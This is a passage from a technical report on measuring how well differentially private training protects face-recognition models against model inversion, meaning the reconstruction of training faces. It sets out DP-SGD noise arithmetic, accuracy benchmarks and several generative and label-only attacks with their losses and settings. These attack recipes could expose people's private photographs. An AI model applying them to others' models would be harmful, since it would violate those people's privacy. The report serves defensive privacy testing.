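DP-SGD adds independent noise to every weight, so the total amount of noise grows with the size of the network. For a network with d weights, the noise in one averaged gradient is a vector of length about

σ · C · √d / B,

where σ is the noise multiplier and B the batch size. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, and only when all the photographs in the batch push in the same direction. If they push in unrelated directions, its length is about C/√B.

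Suppose a network has 25 million weights, about as many as the 50-layer image network ResNet-50, and is trained with batches of 64 and C = 1. The square root of 25 million is 5,000.

| Noise multiplier | Length of the noise | Length of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.125 to 1 |
| 1 | 78 | 0.125 to 1 |

A noise multiplier of 0.01 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, because the noise along the direction of Anna's gradient is a hundredth of that gradient's maximum length. But the whole noise vector is about as long as the signal. A noise multiplier of 1 gives an ε of roughly 2 over 50 passes through 30,000 photographs, and the noise vector is then at least 78 times as long as the signal.

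Training can still work despite this, because the noise takes a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. If the gradient's direction stayed constant, the signal would grow in proportion to T over T steps, and the noise in proportion to √T. At a noise multiplier of 1, the signal from full-length gradients would equal the noise after about 6,100 steps. Real gradients are shorter and change direction, so they take longer.

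In *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with 23.8 million weights on computer-generated faces. Each training step added up 64 clipped updates, each from a group of 32 people. A noise multiplier of 0.02 made the noise about 1.5 times the maximum length of the average update. The researchers measured the share of matching pairs of photographs that the network accepts when its threshold is set to accept one in 1,000 non-matching pairs. The noise cut this share from 79.1% to 72.6%. A network a tenth of the size fell only from 68.9% to 67.6%, but was still less accurate than the larger one.

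De and colleagues showed that large networks can learn privately, though many researchers had concluded from the √d in the formula that they cannot. On CIFAR-10, their 40-layer network was more accurate than a 16-layer one at every ε from 2 to 8, and less accurate only at ε = 1. A larger network is easier to train, and with good settings this can outweigh the extra noise.

Raising the batch size looks like an easy fix, because B divides the noise. But in a larger batch each photograph takes part in more steps, and the accountant demands a higher noise multiplier in return. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) gives the rule of thumb ε ≈ B√T/(σN) for N training examples. It is only good for comparing settings. For the run described earlier, with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, it gives 0.25 where the moments accountant gives 1.26. Solving it for σ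 and substituting shows that the length of the noise is proportional to

C · √(dT) / (εN).

The length of the noise vector depends on the number of training examples but not on the batch size. For the same network, ε and number of steps, the noise vector is 42 times as long with 30,000 face photographs as with 1.27 million images, which is roughly the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

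Large batches still help because small batches push testers into using a small σ, where ε grows faster than the rule predicts. In the face experiments in *Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2019), cutting σ from 2 to 0.5 raised ε from 4.8 to 84.3, an 18-fold increase where the rule predicts a fourfold one.

Face classifiers are also at a disadvantage because they have few photographs per label. With 1,000 people and batches of 64, Anna appears in about one batch in 16, and the network can learn to link her face to her name only from her own 30 photographs. By the calculation in the previous section, at ε = 1 those 30 can shift the outcome of training by at most about 8 standard deviations of the noise, compared with about 1,350 for the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class.

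To tell Anna from 999 other people, the network has to adjust many features at once. If it spreads a total shift of 8 standard deviations of the noise evenly over 64 independent features, each feature moves by one standard deviation, so the noise is as large as the signal. With the same spread, a CIFAR-10 class would still move each feature by 169 standard deviations. At ε = 8, Anna's total shift rises to about 50 standard deviations. An attacker trying to reconstruct her face depends on the same weak signal, so in a face classifier the lost accuracy and the protection against inversion have the same cause.

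### Accuracy on standard image tasks

The most widely cited figures are still from De and colleagues (2022). *End-to-End Differential Privacy* (July 2026) uses them as the best DP-SGD results on CIFAR-10 for networks trained from scratch. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. JFT-4B is an internal Google dataset of four billion labelled images.

| Task | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
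|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | none | 56.8 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet | 70.3 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | JFT-4B | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

The 40-layer network in the first row reaches over 95% accuracy without differential privacy. Private training lowers its accuracy by about 14 percentage points even at ε = 8, and by nearly 40 at ε = 1. A simpler model with fixed, hand-designed filters did better at the stricter ε = 1, reaching 60.3%, but it cannot get much above 71% even without noise.

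ImageNet is harder to learn from random weights. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) raised this to 38.1% by updating only the weights with the largest noisy gradients, and cites 39.2% as the best result. A ResNet-50 trained without differential privacy gets about 76%. ImageNet has as many classes as the face classifier in this report's running example and over 40 times as many images.

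The accuracy lost at a given ε can vary widely. De and colleagues report 79.5% accuracy for a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Hudişteanu and colleagues trained a network of the same design with DP-SGD at the same ε and got 71.0%. Both networks have the same privacy guarantee, so the 8.5-point difference comes from the training recipe. A tester who reports that a private model resists inversion should show that its accuracy is near the best known for its ε.

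*End-to-End Differential Privacy* reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for the 40-layer network that De and colleagues trained from random weights with DP-SGD. The 82.96% figure belongs in a separate column because its privacy guarantee covers the images but not their labels.

### What public data recover

The most effective way to recover accuracy is to train the network on public images without privacy, then fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee covers only the private data. The network learns general features such as edges, textures and shapes from the public images, so it has less to learn during the noisy steps. On CIFAR-10, this raises accuracy at ε = 1 from 56.8% to 94.7%. On ImageNet, the network pretrained on JFT-4B reaches 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% when De and colleagues fine-tuned it without privacy.

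The remaining loss is larger when there are more classes. At ε = 8, Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to 97.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.4 points below the non-private result. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, the same network reached 83.6%, a loss of 6.9 points.

These benchmarks overstate the benefit of pretraining because the public images look like the private ones. Mokhtari and colleagues tested a general image model that classifies CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without training on any of it. On the retina photographs, its AUC was 50.7%, where guessing would give 50%. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The next table gives their AUC on the same photographs for one network design trained in three ways.

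| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, all layers | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet start, last layer only | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet start, all layers | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

Fine-tuning only the last layer reduces the number of noisy weights, and its results hardly depend on ε, but it limits how much the network can adapt. Training all the layers was clearly better at ε = 3 and above, while at ε = 1 the two methods were within about two points of each other.

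Performance on chest X-rays also depends on pretraining. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), networks that started from random weights scored between 50 and 57 on five X-ray collections at every ε up to 9. On PadChest, one of these collections, networks pretrained on ImageNet scored 74.9 at ε ≤ 1 and 77.2 at ε ≤ 9, compared with 88.2 without privacy.

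For a classifier of 1,000 people built on a ResNet-50, the last layer has about 2 million weights, so training it alone makes the noise vector about 3.5 times shorter than training the whole network. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be worthwhile for faces. ImageNet pretraining raised their face-matching score by more than 5 points at the same noise, but freezing layers lowered it roughly in proportion to the number of frozen weights. Partial freezing helped only under heavy noise, where the score was low anyway.

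Pretraining on faces, unlike pretraining on animals and vehicles, can teach the network the faces of people in the private data without the noise that protects them in private training. Public face collections include many celebrities, as does CelebA, the usual source of private data in inversion experiments, and the same person may be in both. The tester has to remove the private people from the public collection by name, because deleting duplicate files would leave other pictures of them.

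### Face models at an ε of 10 or less

There are few published examples. The portrait classifier in Zhang's dissertation kept 99% accuracy at ε = 2.7, but altered copies of the same photograph could appear in both its training and test sets.

Bernau and colleagues used a set-up closer to the usual one for model inversion. They took a network already trained on public faces, replaced its final layers, and trained it privately to recognise 20, 50 or 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of press photographs. The training sets had only 368, 544 and 720 images. The non-private models fitted their training photographs perfectly.

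| People | Images per person | Training accuracy at ε of 3.4 to 4.8 | Training accuracy at ε of 1.5 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 76% | 44% |
| 50 | 11 | 50% | 28% |
| 100 | 7 | 35% | 25% |

These accuracies were measured on the training photographs. As the noise grew, accuracy on new photographs fell to that of a model that always names the most common person. The privacy guarantee was also weaker than a reader might assume from ε alone, because δ was one divided by the number of images, or 0.0027 for the smallest set.

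Xu and colleagues have the best-known result at scale, a person-level ε of 3.9 with a face-matching score of 72.6%, against 75.6% for ordinary training. But nobody trained a network under that guarantee. They trained theirs on 9,047 artificial people with a noise multiplier of 0.02, far too little noise for a useful ε. They then assumed that the score would not fall with more people in each step and proportionally more noise, and calculated ε for 131,000 people per step out of 10 million. The assumption is plausible, since the ratio of signal to noise stays the same, but few developers have faces from 10 million people. Their method also discards the layer that links faces to names, which would otherwise grow by 128 noisy weights per person. The finished network compares faces and does not produce a score for each named person, which the usual inversion attack needs.

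Some papers on private face recognition report very small privacy budgets with almost no loss of accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (2022) gets 99.48% on Labeled Faces in the Wild at an average ε of 0.5, against 99.60% without privacy. It adds noise to each image before the recognition system receives it, and the 0.5 is an average over the image's many components, whose budgets add up to a much larger total. In Bernau and colleagues' test of noisy images, an ε of 0.1 per pixel added up to 6,250 for a photograph of 250 by 250 pixels. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) states a total for the whole image, 20 by default, but it too protects the image before the system receives it, so none of these values can be compared with an ε from DP-SGD.

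### Measuring utility

The basic measure is the model's accuracy on photographs of the same people that were not used in training or tuning. The tester should divide the photographs before making altered copies, tune on one held-out part and report accuracy on another. De and colleagues tuned on 5,000 images set aside from the training set, then retrained on all 50,000 training images and used the official test set only for the final figures.

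Each model's accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. That baseline is 0.1% for 1,000 equally common people, but it is higher when some people have more photographs than others. For Bernau and colleagues' 20 people, it was much higher than 5%. Top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels, is also worth reporting because a model that misnames someone may still have learned a good deal about them. De and colleagues' private ImageNet model ranked the correct label first for 32.4% of photographs and in its top five for 55.8%.

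Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model is, and inversion attacks work by raising that confidence. Calibration measures how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The tester sorts the test photographs into bands by the model's confidence in its top answer, then compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. If a model is about 90% confident on 200 photographs and names 150 of them correctly, the gap in that band is 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all bands, weighted by the number of photographs in each. Two models with equal accuracy can have very different calibration errors, and an attacker may find it much easier to raise the confidence of one than the other.

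An average over all labels can also hide which ones lose the most accuracy. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) compares private and ordinary models trained on 60,000 face photographs, across 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most on the classes where the ordinary model already did poorly. A private face classifier is likely to be least accurate on people with few photographs. If it has stopped recognising them, attacks on their labels will fail and the defence will look good. The tester should therefore record accuracy for each label that the attack will target.

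## Running a generative inversion attack on a private model

Once the target models are trained, the tester attacks each one in the same way. The tester owns the models and should use white-box access, because the DP-SGD guarantee is supposed to hold even against an attacker who has every parameter. A test with more limited access would not check this.

### Why a search over pixels fails

The pixel search of Fredrikson and colleagues recovered faces from small networks trained on greyscale photographs, but it fails on deep ones. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. The network never saw static during training, so it didn't learn to give static low scores. A search that follows the gradient soon reaches a meaningless pattern, called an adversarial example, that the network confidently labels as the target person.

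Zhang and colleagues ran this pixel search against three deep classifiers of CelebA faces. The classifiers assigned the resulting patterns to the intended people, but a separately trained evaluation classifier, used in place of a human judge, identified the right person for 0% of the images. The right person was among its top five predictions for at most 1%. Judged by this attack alone, all three classifiers would look private, although none had a defense.

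### Stage one: training a generator on public faces

The remedy is to search only among images that look like faces. The attacker collects photographs of people outside the private data and trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of competing networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator D learns to score real photographs above generated ones, while G learns to make images that D scores highly. With x standing for a public photograph, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

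min over G, max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))].

Zhang and colleagues add a term that rewards variety. If the target model cannot tell the generator's faces apart, the search has nothing to follow. The term is

L_div = E[ ‖F(G(z₁)) − F(G(z₂))‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ],

where F gives the target model's internal features for an image. It is large when different latent vectors produce faces that the target model represents differently. G maximises it with a weight of 0.5. Because F belongs to one particular target model, this generator has to be retrained for each model under attack. When Zhang and colleagues compared many target models, they dropped the term so that all of them could share one generator.

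The public photographs need no labels. Cutting the number of people in them from 1,000 to 100 lowered attack accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Using photographs from a different collection, with more sunglasses and different framing, lowered it by 21 to 30 points, and aligning and cropping the faces restored 14 to 19 of those. An attacker therefore gains more from photographs that resemble the private ones than from a large number of photographs.

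### Stage two: searching the generator's inputs

The attacker now freezes both networks of the GAN and searches for the latent vector whose face the target model most readily calls Anna:

ẑ = the z that minimises L_prior(z) + λ · L_id(z), with

L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)) and L_id(z) = −log C(G(z)).

C is the probability that the target model assigns to Anna, and the identity loss L_id falls as C rises. The prior loss L_prior falls as the discriminator scores the face as more realistic, which steers the search away from unrealistic faces the generator can produce. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 100. They optimized z from five random starting points, taking 1,500 gradient steps through the target model and the generator each time, and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

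The next table gives their results on the CelebA classifiers for attacks that started without a blurred or partly hidden picture of the person. The prior-only baseline uses the public photographs and ignores the target model. All figures are percentages.

| Target network | Pixel search | Prior only | Generative attack | Generative attack, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
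| ResNet-152 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 72 |
| face.evoLVe | 0 | 0 | 46 | 76 |

The prior-only baseline produced realistic faces of the wrong people. Its scores of zero show that the 46% came from the target model, not from the generator's ability to produce plausible celebrity faces.

### What later attacks changed

**Training the GAN with the target model's scores.** The GAN of Zhang and colleagues learns what faces in general look like. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) first run every public photograph through the target model and record its scores. A stranger's picture might score 60% Anna and 30% someone else. Their discriminator has to reproduce those scores as well as spot fakes, which pushes the generator to draw the features that the target model uses to tell people apart. An extra term penalises the generator for faces that the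 target model can't classify confidently, on the reasoning that a model is confident about its own training data. Their second stage searches for a distribution of latent vectors, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single point, so it can produce many pictures of Anna with different poses and expressions.

A later variant, PLG-MI, uses the target model to find the public photographs that most resemble each label, and trains a generator that takes the label as an input. Zhou and colleagues' survey also describes attacks that replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

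**High-resolution generators and a different loss.** *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator that doesn't depend on the target model. The generator is StyleGAN2, which others had already trained on high-quality portraits, and the attack uses it unchanged against many classifiers. The attack also leaves out the discriminator, because it keeps the search close to the public photographs when the aim is to approach the private ones.

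They also replaced the identity loss. The slope of −log C with respect to Anna's logit, the raw score that the network later converts to a probability, is C − 1. At a probability of 0.5 the slope is −0.5, and at 0.99 it is only −0.01. A face that fools the model early therefore stops changing early, before it has picked up much of Anna. Struppek and colleagues use a distance from hyperbolic geometry instead, the Poincaré distance:

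d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ).

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is 0.9999 at Anna's position and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the loss stays large enough to guide the attack even when Anna's probability is high.

The rest of their method is mostly selection. For each label they generate 2,000 random faces, keep the 200 that the target model scores highest, and optimise those, cropping each face at random at every step so that it has to score well in more than one position. They then score 100 random crops and resizings of each finished face and keep the 50 faces that score best across them. The full method reached 94.0% against a classifier trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 actors and actresses. It reached 76.0% with the old cross-entropy loss, −log C, 80.5% without the final selection, and 79.4%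 with a discriminator penalty added back.

**Attacks that see only labels.** Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, work without gradients or confidence scores. They generate random faces until the target model calls one of them Anna. Around that latent vector z they pick N = 32 random points at distance R, ask the model to label the face at each, and compute

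g = (1/N) · Σₙ Φ(z + R·uₙ) · uₙ,

where uₙ is the direction of the n-th point and Φ is −1 if the label is no longer Anna and 0 if it still is. Moving z along g takes it away from the points that lost the label. When all 32 points keep the label, the attack multiplies R by 1.3 and starts again. The reasoning is that a face far from any boundary is a typical Anna, while a face near a boundary only just passes for her.

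On a CelebA classifier, accuracy rose with radius, from 23% for faces that had reached a radius of 2 to 80% for those that had reached 12.55. Accuracy fell at larger radii, which few labels reached. The attack needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. It scored 75.7%, close to the 82% that the white-box attack of Chen and colleagues reached on the same classifier, and far above the 32% of the original generative attack.

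### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Measured attack accuracy is a lower bound on how much private information a model leaks, because it records what one attacker achieved with one set of tools. A low figure can mean that the model holds little information about Anna or that the attacker's search got stuck before finding it.

*MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of attack matters by running a dozen attack set-ups on undefended networks trained on FaceScrub, one network for images of 64 by 64 pixels and another for 224 by 224. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent for six of the set-ups. LOKT is a label-only attack that trains its own copy of the target model from the labels it collects, then inverts the copy with gradients.

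| Attack | Access | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | white-box | 15.3 | 7.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | white-box | 40.4 | 25.2 |
| Struppek and colleagues | white-box | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| PLG-MI | white-box | 99.8 | 92.6 |
| Kahla and colleagues | label-only | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LOKT | label-only | 83.4 | 32.8 |

The attacks in the first and fourth rows target the same 64-by-64 network, but the first recovers about a seventh of the people and the other recovers nearly all of them. A tester who ran only the first attack would report that the network resists inversion. If the tester then added DP-SGD and the attack's success rate fell from 15% to 5%, they would credit differential privacy with cutting the risk by two thirds, when both figures might mostly reflect a weak attack.

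The ranking of attacks also changes with the setting. The attack of Chen and colleagues reached 82% on CelebA when public and private photographs came from the same collection. It reached 5.7% when Struppek and colleagues trained its generator on portraits that included hair and background and attacked a FaceScrub classifier. Trying several attacks on one's own models is therefore more reliable than choosing the top-ranked attack from a published comparison.

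Qiu and colleagues also ran the Plug and Play attack against defended models. The attack succeeded on 97.2% of the targeted people when the model was an undefended ResNet-152. Four of the five defences they applied during training left attack accuracy at about 95% or higher, and the mutual information penalty that Wang and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to differential privacy left it at 99% to 100%.

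### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A strong general attack can fail against a particular defence for a reason the attacker could easily fix. Many published defences against adversarial examples failed once someone adjusted the attack to them. An adaptive attack is one that the tester has retuned for a specific defence.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured how much this matters for inversion. They kept the Plug and Play attack's generator and the target models, but changed the loss and raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. For the loss, they used either plain cross-entropy or a version that gives the wrong labels slightly negative weights. As Anna's probability approaches 1, the slope of the loss with respect to her logit settles at about −0.05 with the negative weights, but goes to zero with plain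 cross-entropy.

They tested 13 ways of training the target: no defence, eight published defences against inversion, a method built to make a network easy to fool, training on blends of two images, and adversarial training at two strengths. On FaceScrub, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for all of these except the easily fooled network. The table shows some of the ResNet-152 results, as the share of reconstructions that a standard evaluation classifier assigned to the right person.

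| Training of the target model | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.943 | 0.823 | 0.969 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.911 | 0.105 | 0.692 |
| Planted trapdoors | 0.926 | 0.401 | 0.873 |
| Training only the later layers | 0.891 | 0.151 | 0.459 |
| Blended images | 0.971 | 0.488 | 0.906 |
| Made easy to fool | 0.941 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Negative label smoothing trains a network to be overconfident, which leaves the attack with little gradient to follow. It seemed to lower leakage by 72 percentage points compared with no defence under the standard attack, but the difference was only 28 points under the retuned attacks. The defence's designers had tested it against cross-entropy and a higher learning rate separately, but Smith and colleagues point out that they never combined the two. The network with planted trapdoors, which steer the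 search towards a decoy pattern, leaked more under a retuned attack than the undefended network did under the standard one.

None of the 13 conditions used DP-SGD or any other method that clips gradients or adds noise to them, so the factors of 1.16 to 6.59 don't show how much a private model's leakage would rise. Leakage tripled under the most similar defence, which trains only the later layers of a network pretrained on public images. Developers sometimes do the same to reduce the noise in private training.

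The new settings do not always help. The best choice depends on the combination of attack and target, and the tester can only find it by trying. Smith and colleagues made the same two changes to IF-GMI, a newer attack that also adjusts the generator's internal layers. On the undefended network, the changes reduced the attack's success from 0.976 to 0.908 or 0.781, depending on the loss, and they did not help on most of the other models either. On the network with negative label smoothing, they raised success from 0.087 to 0.532. As described above, Struppek and colleagues had found cross-entropy much worse than their own loss at the original learning rate.

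### Retuning for a target trained with DP-SGD

Published tests have rarely tuned the attack to each private model. Zhang and colleagues list one set of attack settings for all five of their digit classifiers, which range from no privacy to ε = 0.1. *Robust Privacy* (2026) ran the label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues on face classifiers trained with DP-SGD, also using the same attack setting for every defence. Even so, the attack succeeded for 44% of labels when the classifier was 97.3% accurate.

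A network trained with DP-SGD tends to be less confident than an ordinary one. Clipping limits how much each photograph can push the model's scores towards its label, noise makes the learned weights less precise, and a model that often misidentifies people has little basis for high confidence. The size of the drop depends on the training recipe, so the tester should measure it before choosing attack settings, by recording the probability that each target model gives to the right person on held-out photographs.

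Struppek and colleagues introduced the Poincaré loss because the slope of cross-entropy vanishes when the target model is confident. That problem does not arise at low confidence. If the best available face gets a probability of only 0.2, the slope is −0.8. The Poincaré loss depends only on the proportions among the logits, so it is unaffected if a private model's logits are all proportionally smaller than usual. Either loss could work better, so the tester should run both, along with the version with negative weights, at the standard learning rate and at ten times that rate.

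**Balancing identity and realism.** With λ = 100, the gradient of the weighted identity loss with respect to Anna's logit has magnitude 1 when her probability is 0.99 and 80 when it is 0.2. The prior loss does not grow to match, so when the model is unsure, the search can drift towards unrealistic faces. A smaller λ may work better, and the best value probably differs between ε = 1 and ε = 8.

Chen and colleagues' method for training the generator assumes that the target model makes confident predictions on its private data. If a private model is unsure even about real photographs of Anna, the term that penalizes uncertain predictions pushes the generator towards images that the model classifies more confidently than those photographs. The tester should try lowering the weight of that term or removing it. The model's scores on public photographs also carry less information than usual, so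 the tester should run an ordinary pretrained generator for comparison.

**Starting points and steps.** Keeping the best 200 of 2,000 random faces helps only if the target model ranks them well. If a private model ranks them badly, the ones kept are close to a random sample, and it helps to start with more of them and run the search for longer.

The noise of DP-SGD leaves random quirks in the model's parameters, and a search that follows them closely produces a face that fits only this network. Zhou and colleagues describe two attacks that could help. LOMMA trains extra copies of the target model and optimises the face against all of them together. AlignMI averages the gradient over slightly altered versions of the image at each step. Both only process the released model, so the privacy guarantee still covers them. Optimising one face against several private models trained on the same photographs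 with different noise would go beyond the guarantee for a single model, because each model uses the private data again and the privacy budgets add up.

The label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues cannot start until the target model classifies a generated face as the target person. If that happens once in 5,000 faces, the attack needs about 5,000 queries before its first step, on top of the usual 10,000 to 16,000. A model trained with heavy noise may never predict some labels. The tester should count those cases as failed attacks but also report them separately, because a model that never predicts a person's label is also useless to its owner for recognizing that person.

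A label-only attack is worth running even when white-box access is available. An attacker with all the parameters can do anything a label-only attacker can, so if the label-only attack recovers more people from a private model, the white-box search needs more work.

The six budgets and two non-private models suggested earlier, each trained three times, make 24 targets. Struppek and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics card to produce 200 images for a label. At that rate, attacking 100 labels on every target would take 200 hours with one attack setting, and 1,200 hours with all six combinations of three losses and two learning rates. Trying the six settings on only ten labels per target, then attacking the other 90 with the best setting, would take 300 hours (120 for tuning and 180 for the final attack). Keeping the two groups of labels separate also prevents a lucky result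 during tuning from inflating the reported attack accuracy. The non-private models need as much tuning as the private ones, because the undefended network of Smith and colleagues also leaked more under a retuned attack.

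## Scoring the reconstructions

An attack on 100 people can produce thousands of faces, so researchers usually use a second network, the evaluation classifier, to determine which ones show the right person. They train it on the same private photographs and labels as the target model, and the attacker never uses it. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigns to the label under attack. If an attack makes ten pictures of each of 100 people, and the classifier assigns 430 of the 1,000 pictures to the right person, the top-1 attack accuracy is 43%.

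Top-5 attack accuracy counts a picture as a success if the right person is among the classifier's five highest scores. It includes near misses that top-1 ignores, but it gives full credit even when the classifier scores four other people higher. When Qiu and colleagues ran the label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues on small images, it scored 35% top-1 and 61% top-5.

Both measures record only whether a reconstruction matches the right person, but a face of the wrong person can still reveal Anna's sex or age. Zhang and colleagues measured this with classifiers that each detect one attribute. Their attack got the person's sex right in 74% of reconstructions, compared with 51% for faces made from public data alone. For glasses, the figures were 90% and 78%.

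### What the evaluation classifier needs

Zhang and colleagues introduced attack accuracy with two requirements for the evaluation classifier. It must differ from the target model, because the search may exploit patterns that only the target model responds to. It must also be very accurate on the private labels, because its mistakes lower the score. Their classifier labeled 96% of real photographs correctly. Recent evaluation classifiers are about as accurate. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports 96.5% on FaceScrub and 94.9% on CelebA.

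Testers usually meet the first requirement by giving the evaluator a different architecture from the target, but the evaluator can still pick up the target's quirks in other ways. The two networks may start from the same pretrained weights. The tester may train the evaluator on the target model's outputs, or tune the attack until the evaluator's score goes up. Zhang and colleagues broke their own rule in one case by building their evaluation classifier on face.evoLVe, the same design as one of their three target models. Attack accuracy was highest against that target, though only by two points.

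The evaluation classifier has no privacy protection, so a tester who works with real customers' faces should delete it after the test or guard it as carefully as the photographs.

### Distances, pixels and image quality

Attack accuracy gives only a yes or a no for each picture, so papers usually add some continuous measures. Two of them use the evaluation classifier's internal features, meaning the list of numbers f(x) that its second-to-last layer computes for an image x. For a reconstruction x̂ and Anna's n private photographs x₁ to xₙ,

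distance to the class centre = ‖ f(x̂) − (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) ‖,

nearest-neighbour distance = minᵢ ‖ f(x̂) − f(xᵢ) ‖.

The distance to the centre is small for a typical picture of Anna, but it can be large for a faithful copy of one unusual photograph. The nearest-neighbour distance is small for such a copy, but one lucky match can also make it small. It is more useful for testing record-level privacy, which is supposed to hide single photographs. If reconstructions are closer to Anna's training photographs than to her held-out ones, the model has revealed something about particular images. Readers have to check which distance a paper means, because Qiu and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour version "feature distance".

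Neither distance has a natural scale. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, realistic faces of the wrong people had an average nearest-neighbour distance of 2,369, and the attack that recovered 46% of people had 1,924, only 19% lower. The features can also mislead. The next table shows Qiu and colleagues' results for attacks on a FaceScrub classifier with 224-by-224-pixel images. Mirror is another white-box attack that searches the inputs of a StyleGAN generator. FaceNet is a separate face-recognition network whose features place photographs of the same person close together.

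| Attack | Top-1 accuracy | Distance, evaluator's features | Distance, FaceNet features | FID | Picked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.3% | 134.6 | 1.328 | 119.8 | 3.5% |
| Mirror | 34.8% | 197.7 | 1.049 | 59.6 | 49.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with LOMMA | 73.5% | 136.7 | 0.953 | 111.2 | 7.4% |
| Struppek and colleagues | 91.3% | 167.5 | 0.774 | 46.2 | 56.4% |
| PLG-MI | 92.6% | 135.6 | 0.730 | 117.9 | 32.6% |

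The attack that recovered 7% of people produced reconstructions closer to the private photographs than the attack that recovered 91%, when distance was measured with the evaluator's features. FaceNet distances fall steadily as attack accuracy rises, so a tester who reports only one distance should use features from a network like FaceNet.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures image quality. It compares all the reconstructions with all the private photographs, using the features of a network trained on ImageNet. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the features in each set,

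FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

A low FID means that the reconstructions are realistic and varied, but not necessarily that they show the right people, since a generator that ignored the target model could score well. PLG-MI has more than twice the FID of the attack by Struppek and colleagues at nearly the same accuracy, mostly because its generator produces worse images.

Pixel similarity scores compare a reconstruction with one particular original. The most basic is the mean squared error (MSE) between their pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale, 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) for pixels between 0 and 1, so higher is better. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. These scores suit gradient inversion, where the attacker wants to recover a specific input. Model inversion usually recovers a representative face, as Zhou and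 colleagues point out, so there may be no original to compare it with. A good likeness of Anna also scores badly if her face is turned slightly to the left.

Zhang and colleagues used PSNR to score attacks that start from a damaged photograph. When the centre of the face was hidden, a network that filled the gap using only public data reached a PSNR of 25.5, and the evaluation classifier recognised 34% of its faces. The inversion attack on VGG16, starting from blurred photographs, had a lower PSNR of 22.0, but the classifier recognised 43% of its faces.

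The scores are even less useful for a weak attack. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data reconstruction attacks, reports that with 1,000 training images, a pixel search had a PSNR of 7.98 against an undefended face model and 7.87 against one trained with differential privacy. Comparing two images of random static would give about 7.8. With 20,000 training images, the private model appeared to leak more, with a PSNR of 9.69 against 9.04, but the attack recovers too little to show which model leaks more.

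### Faces that only a classifier recognises

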